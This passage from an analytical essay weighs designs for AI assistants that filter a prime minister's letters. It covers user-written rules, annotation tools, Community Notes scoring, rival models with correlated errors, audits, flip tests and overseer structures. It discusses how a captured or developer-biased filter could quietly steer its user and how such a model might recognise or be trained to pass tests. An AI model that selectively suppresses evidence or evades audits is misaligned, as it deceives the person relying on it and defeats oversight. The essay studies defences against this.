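The chance of capture would change too. An intelligence service, or a developer trying to defeat a bill, would gain much more from capturing a filter that serves fifty governments than from capturing one that serves a single government. But fifty governments could pay for better tests than one could, compare verdicts, and spot a campaign that sends each of them only a few letters. They would have to be willing to show one another their mail, and the two sides in a missile negotiation almost certainly wouldn't be.

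## Which designs limit the filter's power, and what does each leave open?

The prime minister can accept a higher chance of capture if a captured filter could do less damage. Restricting what the filter can do may therefore help her as much as making capture less likely. Designers have proposed several such restrictions, which differ mainly in whom she must trust instead of the developer.

### Acting only on what someone can check

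The simplest restriction is to let the assistant act on a letter only for forgery, threats, a false identity or a factual claim that records contradict. The assistant must then give a reason that an official can confirm, such as that no institute exists at the address on the letterhead. A developer that wanted the treaty signed could no longer suppress the inspector's letter by having the assistant call it manipulative.

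This doesn't stop skilled attackers, who can avoid all four, and it leaves the assistant free to choose whose claims to check. Suppose 90 people argue on each side, and 18 letters on each side contain a small error that doesn't affect the argument, such as the wrong date for an inspection. The assistant checks every letter from opponents but only half of those from supporters, so it blocks 18 letters from opponents and 9 from supporters. If each argument shifts the prime minister's log-odds by 0.1, as before, her belief that the treaty is good rises from 50% to 71%. An official who reviewed the 27 blocked letters would find a real error in every one.

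To prevent this, the assistant could check every letter, or a random sample, and correct small errors in a note instead of blocking the letter.

### Rules that the prime minister writes

She could also write the criteria herself, for example by telling the assistant to show her all first-hand accounts from inspectors, to count fifty copies of an argument as one, and never to hold back a letter just because it is frightening. This takes some power away from the developer and makes capture easier to notice, because an official can compare each decision with a written rule. But the assistant still has to interpret the rules. If nobody has specified whether a translator who accompanied the inspectors counts as an inspector, the assistant will fall back on its training.

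The problem is more serious if someone influenced her before she wrote the rules. Suppose that in spring the intelligence service convinces her that arms companies pay most retired officials to write letters. She tells the assistant to hold every letter from a retired official until her staff have checked the writer's finances, and the inspector's letter is still waiting when she signs. The effect of a single AI conversation may mostly fade within months, but a rule she wrote that afternoon would stay in force.

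She could give each rule an expiry date, but that helps only if she sees some of the letters the rule held back. Otherwise, when she decides whether to renew the rule, she will see only the evidence it let through. She could also write her rules before a dispute begins, when fewer people have a reason to influence them, and ask a colleague who usually disagrees with her to read them.

*Design sketches for a more sensible world*, an overview of proposals for AI tools, describes "guardian angels" that run in the background and warn people before they do something they might regret. Such a tool could point out that she is writing a permanent rule about retired officials an hour after reading an attack on them. But the tool would then have to make its own prediction of what she might regret.

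### Adding context and keeping the letter

Two of the tools in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) would leave the original text unchanged. The first is rhetoric highlighting, in which an AI system splits a text into its explicit and implied claims, looks up the cited sources, and checks for problems such as selective quotation, loaded language and misleading statistics. The system then decides which problems to mark. The reader sees the marked sentences underlined and can open a one-line explanation of each.

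Forethought estimates that marking up 30 pages, or an hour's reading, could take 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) and cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars. At that rate, marking up 3,000 one-page letters would cost between $100 and tens of thousands of dollars, which a government could easily afford for a missile treaty.

The system would probably underline the inspector's sentence about dead families but not the part about mobile launchers. That seems much milder than a warning about the whole letter, although doubt about one sentence might still spread to the rest. Forethought also suggests that writers could run the tool on their own drafts. The inspector could then tone down his ending, but the intelligence service could also rewrite a letter until nothing was underlined.

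The second tool, provenance tracing, follows a claim through the documents that repeat it, back to the original data, and rates the reliability of each link. Tracing the figure of 18 violations at 20 sites would lead to the inspection records, where the prime minister could see how the inspectors had chosen the sites. Tracing might also reveal that forty letters citing six reports all go back to one press release.

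But the tool can make a mistake at every link. If it gets each link right 95% of the time, it gets a chain of five right only 77% of the time. Forethought also points out that citations are mostly objective, whereas judgements of credibility are not. The inspector saw equipment move overnight and has no document to cite, so a system that looks for documents might rate him below a lobbyist who cites many.

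Neither tool chooses which letters the prime minister reads, so a captured assistant could annotate all 3,000 perfectly and still rank the inspector's letter 340th. If the prime minister took five of her twenty letters at random, she would have a 41% chance of seeing a point that one letter in ten makes. This would protect widely shared arguments, but it would almost never bring her a letter that only one inspector could have written.

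### Notes that both sides find helpful

Somebody also has to write the context, and whoever does so could slant it. X's Community Notes deal with this by requiring raters who usually disagree to find a note helpful before X shows it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe the scoring method, which splits each rating into parts. In simplified form:

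$$\text{rating} \approx \mu + i_{\text{rater}} + i_{\text{note}} + f_{\text{rater}} \times f_{\text{note}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings and $i_{\text{rater}}$ is how generous this rater is. The product at the end measures how well the rater's leaning matches the note's. The note's score is $i_{\text{note}}$, the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms.

Suppose 90 treaty supporters and 10 opponents rate two notes, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. Every supporter and no opponent likes the first note, so its average is 0.9. Seven in ten people on each side like the second, so its average is 0.7. A simple vote would favour the first note. The formula puts the first note's popularity down to the raters' leanings and scores it at about 0.5, halfway between the two sides, while the second stays at 0.7. (This ignores $\mu$ and differences in generosity.)

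The rule makes it hard for one side, or the developer, to control the context, but most notes never appear. In data De and colleagues collected up to May 2026, 9.0% of human-written notes and 14.1% of AI-written notes reached "helpful" status. For notes that an AI drafts and people help revise, the figure was 1.8%, and half of these had five raters or fewer.

Some of the hidden notes were accurate, though many were presumably bad. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never won enough agreement to be shown. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health posts never got enough votes for a verdict either way. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes reaching "helpful" status has broadly fallen since May 2024.

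Notes also tend to arrive late. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, found a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note. On average, half of the reposts a post received in its first 36 hours came within 6.25 hours. A visible note cut later reposts by 61.2%, but total reposts by only 14.9% because it came so late. Notes also had less effect on political posts.

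The missing notes would matter to a prime minister with three weeks, though an 18-hour delay wouldn't matter much. Supporters of the treaty might well rate an accurate note about the mobile launchers as unhelpful, so the rule in effect lets each side block facts that hurt it. The rule also corrects only for divisions that show up in past ratings. If officials usually split along party lines but nearly all want this treaty, their agreement on a note is weak evidence that the note is accurate.

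Her letters are confidential, so she would have to rely on a few officials to rate them, and one keen official could have a lot of influence. Even on X, a small group of very active raters can make the results less stable. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) studies this problem by simulating different mixes of raters.

Her office could save effort by writing one note about a misleading figure and attaching it to every letter that repeats the figure. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tried this with notes from X and posts on Bluesky, another social network. Of 340 claims, 140 had also appeared on Bluesky. When an automated system chose which posts should get an existing note, it was right 72.6% of the time, so more than a quarter of its notes would have gone under posts they didn't fit.

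### Several filters from rival suppliers

The prime minister could use several filters if no single one deserves that much trust. In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, the ETH Zurich researcher Dirk Helbing (2015) asked whether companies or the state should make the information filters that people increasingly need. He distrusted both, because a company might want clicks on advertisements and a government might want to promote nationalism. Even a well-meaning designer can choose the wrong goal, and everyone who uses that filter then makes the same mistake, perhaps for years before people notice.

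Helbing therefore recommended that people create, share and adapt their own filters and use several at once, such as one that shows the most controversial material and another that shows surprises. Bluesky already works partly this way. Arora and colleagues explain that its underlying protocol supports independent labelling services, whose labels can be used across different apps. Someone who distrusts one labeller can switch to another without leaving the network.

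Rival suppliers offer real protection against deliberate capture, because an intelligence service that has corrupted one company still has to corrupt the next. They offer much less protection against honest mistakes if their models tend to make the same ones. Researchers measure this with error correlation, which is 0 if two models make mistakes independently and 1 if they always make them together. If $n$ models have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

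$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to each of 400 prompts. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. As a result, the three models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from competing companies.

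In the prime minister's pile of 1,000 messages, one filter wrongly flagged 38 of the 950 honest ones. Suppose her office now blocks only the messages that two such filters both flag. If the filters' errors were independent, the office would wrongly block one or two honest messages. With a correlation of 0.56 between the filters' errors, it would wrongly block about 22, only 16 fewer than with one filter.

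Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and found that the models' answers together were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

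Shared training data is an obvious possible cause. If several developers train their models on much the same text, and frightening letters from strangers in that text are usually scams, all the models may learn to distrust the inspector. But researchers haven't established the cause. Hossain and colleagues tested one common fine-tuning method on three small models and found that it slightly lowered the correlation.

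*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

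Evidence is mixed on whether changing supplier helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between the correlation for leading models from different companies (0.42) and that for Google's Gemini models (0.40). But the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models whose weights anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

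The small models were much less accurate, so they would be poor filters by themselves. They might be more useful as an alarm, with a person reading any letter on which a small model disagrees with the main filter. None of these studies tested models on manipulative letters, where the correlations could be quite different.

### Testing the filter

An audit could show that a filter is biased before anyone knows why. In a paired test, the auditor could compare how the filter treats the inspector's letter and an opposing letter, in which another retired inspector describes two inspections that uncovered hidden missiles and warns that families will die if the prime minister *doesn't* sign. Good opposing letters are hard to write because the arguments for and against a real treaty don't match point for point. If the opposing letter is weaker or less accurate, the test partly measures that difference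 rather than the filter's bias.

Bias towards the developer is easier to test for. Forethought proposes "flip tests", which change only the organisation in a scenario to measure whether a model favours its maker. The auditor could send the resigned engineer's letter twice, once accusing the assistant's developer and once accusing a competitor. A third version, accusing a drug company of hiding failed tests, could reveal a bias in favour of AI companies in general. Forethought suggests publishing such results as part of a wider evaluation of "epistemic virtue", which would also cover flattery, manipulation and overconfidence. The testers should sometimes change their methods so that developers can't simply train models to pass.

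The number of letters an auditor needs depends mostly on the size of the bias. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the filter's false-positive rates for the two sides. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the auditor needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

honest arguments on each side. The table compares this number with the effect of each bias on the prime minister in the earlier example with 180 arguments.

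| False positives, for and against signing | Her belief that the treaty is good | Honest arguments needed per side |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 22% | 86% | about 40 |
| 7% and 17% | 71% | about 160 |
| 10% and 14% | 59% | about 1,000 |
| 5% and 7% | 54% | about 2,200 |

The letters in that debate would be enough to expose the first filter, but they wouldn't reliably expose the others. Small biases can also add up. With 900 independent arguments on each side, rates of 5% and 7% would move her to 86%, and an auditor who examined all 1,800 would detect the bias only about 43% of the time. Few debates contain that many independent arguments, but a filter she uses for years might handle as many on a single subject.

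Auditors can write extra letters, and they need fewer if they write them in closely matched pairs, one supporting and one opposing. In the best case, where the filter flags the opposing letter every time it flags the supporting one, about 400 pairs are enough to detect a difference between flag rates of 5% for supporting letters and 7% for opposing ones. However, the invented letters may not resemble real ones, or the assistant may recognise the test.

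An outside reviewer should therefore also read a random sample of the letters that the filter blocked. The office has to draw this sample from its own records, because a captured assistant might leave out the embarrassing cases. The reviewer also needs some letters that got through. If he finds twenty honest opponents and ten honest supporters among the blocked letters, he can't tell whether the filter is biased until he knows how many of each wrote in. He also has to look at letters that the assistant delayed, summarised or ranked low. Otherwise, the developer could avoid scrutiny by never formally blocking anything.

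Random sampling is poor at catching rare, targeted interference. If the filter wrongly blocks four crucial letters over several years and the reviewer reads a random 5% of everything it blocks, he has a 19% chance of seeing at least one of them. Flip tests on subjects where the developer has something to gain seem more promising.

### Which letters are honest?

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows which arguments are honest, and trained readers agree only moderately about that. Suppose a tenth of the letters that reviewers accept as honest are really manipulative, and the filter flags 90% of those. The auditor would then measure false-positive rates of 5% and 7% as 13.5% and 15.3%, and would need about 6,000 letters per side instead of 2,200.

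If the reviewers share the filter's bias, checking more letters won't reveal it. A reviewer who also distrusts frightened officials will classify the inspector's letter as manipulative, record no false positive, and conclude that the filter is fair. The reviewers should include both supporters and opponents of the treaty, and they should decide which letters are honest before seeing the filter's verdicts. They could count only the letters that both groups judge honest, much as Community Notes does, but that would exclude the contested letters, where a biased filter can most easily steer the person it protects.

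An audit also covers only what its contract specifies. Experts who test whether a model helps people build weapons or break into computers may never test how it sorts letters. The prime minister's contract would have to cover political filtering and filtering in the developer's own interest. It should also entitle the auditor to see every standing instruction and outside blocklist, and require new tests after each update. Ideally, the auditor would also have access to the model's inner workings and training data, which the only team that failed in the 2025 hidden-objective experiment did not have.

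### Who checks the checkers?

Each of these designs moves a judgement from the developer to someone else. People have to choose which claims to check, advise the prime minister on her rules, rate the notes, pick the suppliers and decide which test letters are honest. Any of these people could be biased or captured too.

Giving the work to another AI leaves the question of whether to trust that AI. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether people would trust the models behind such tools not to be subtly biased. One of the writers replied that this might hold some of the tools back, and suggested tests of epistemic virtue as a partial answer. But if a model grades the tests, its own mistakes can affect the results. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if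 it would have given the same one.

Dividing the judgement between people can help considerably, depending on what powers they get. Suppose two overseers each have a 10% chance of capture, and they can remove a letter only if both agree. The chance that both are captured is 1% if the risks are independent and 5.5% if they have a correlation of 0.5. But if either overseer can remove a letter alone, the chance that at least one is captured is 19% when the risks are independent, which leaves the inspector worse off than with a single overseer.

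So the additional people should be able to restore letters but not remove them. The assistant could hold a suspicious letter, and a supporter of the treaty, an opponent and a private secretary could each put it back in the prime minister's pile. But a manipulator would then need to fool only one of them. If he has an independent 20% chance of fooling each, he succeeds 49% of the time. That risk seems acceptable for arguments, since she can read one more letter with a note underneath, but not for forged orders or threats.

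Dividing oversight among three overseers protects the prime minister better against the capture of one than against a mistake they all share. If all three think that frightened officials are usually lobbyists, none of them will restore the inspector's letter. Helbing wanted opposition parties and their experts, as well as the government, to have access to the most powerful AI systems, so that the opposition could challenge the government's choice of goals. Opposition politicians can't read the prime minister's confidential post, but they could run the same filter on public letters and publish any bias they find.

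The inspector is the person most likely to dispute the assistant's decision to hold his letter, but he can do so only if someone tells him about it. An automatic notice would give him time to contact her office or a member of parliament before she signs. But the intelligence service would also learn from such notices which of its drafts had failed.
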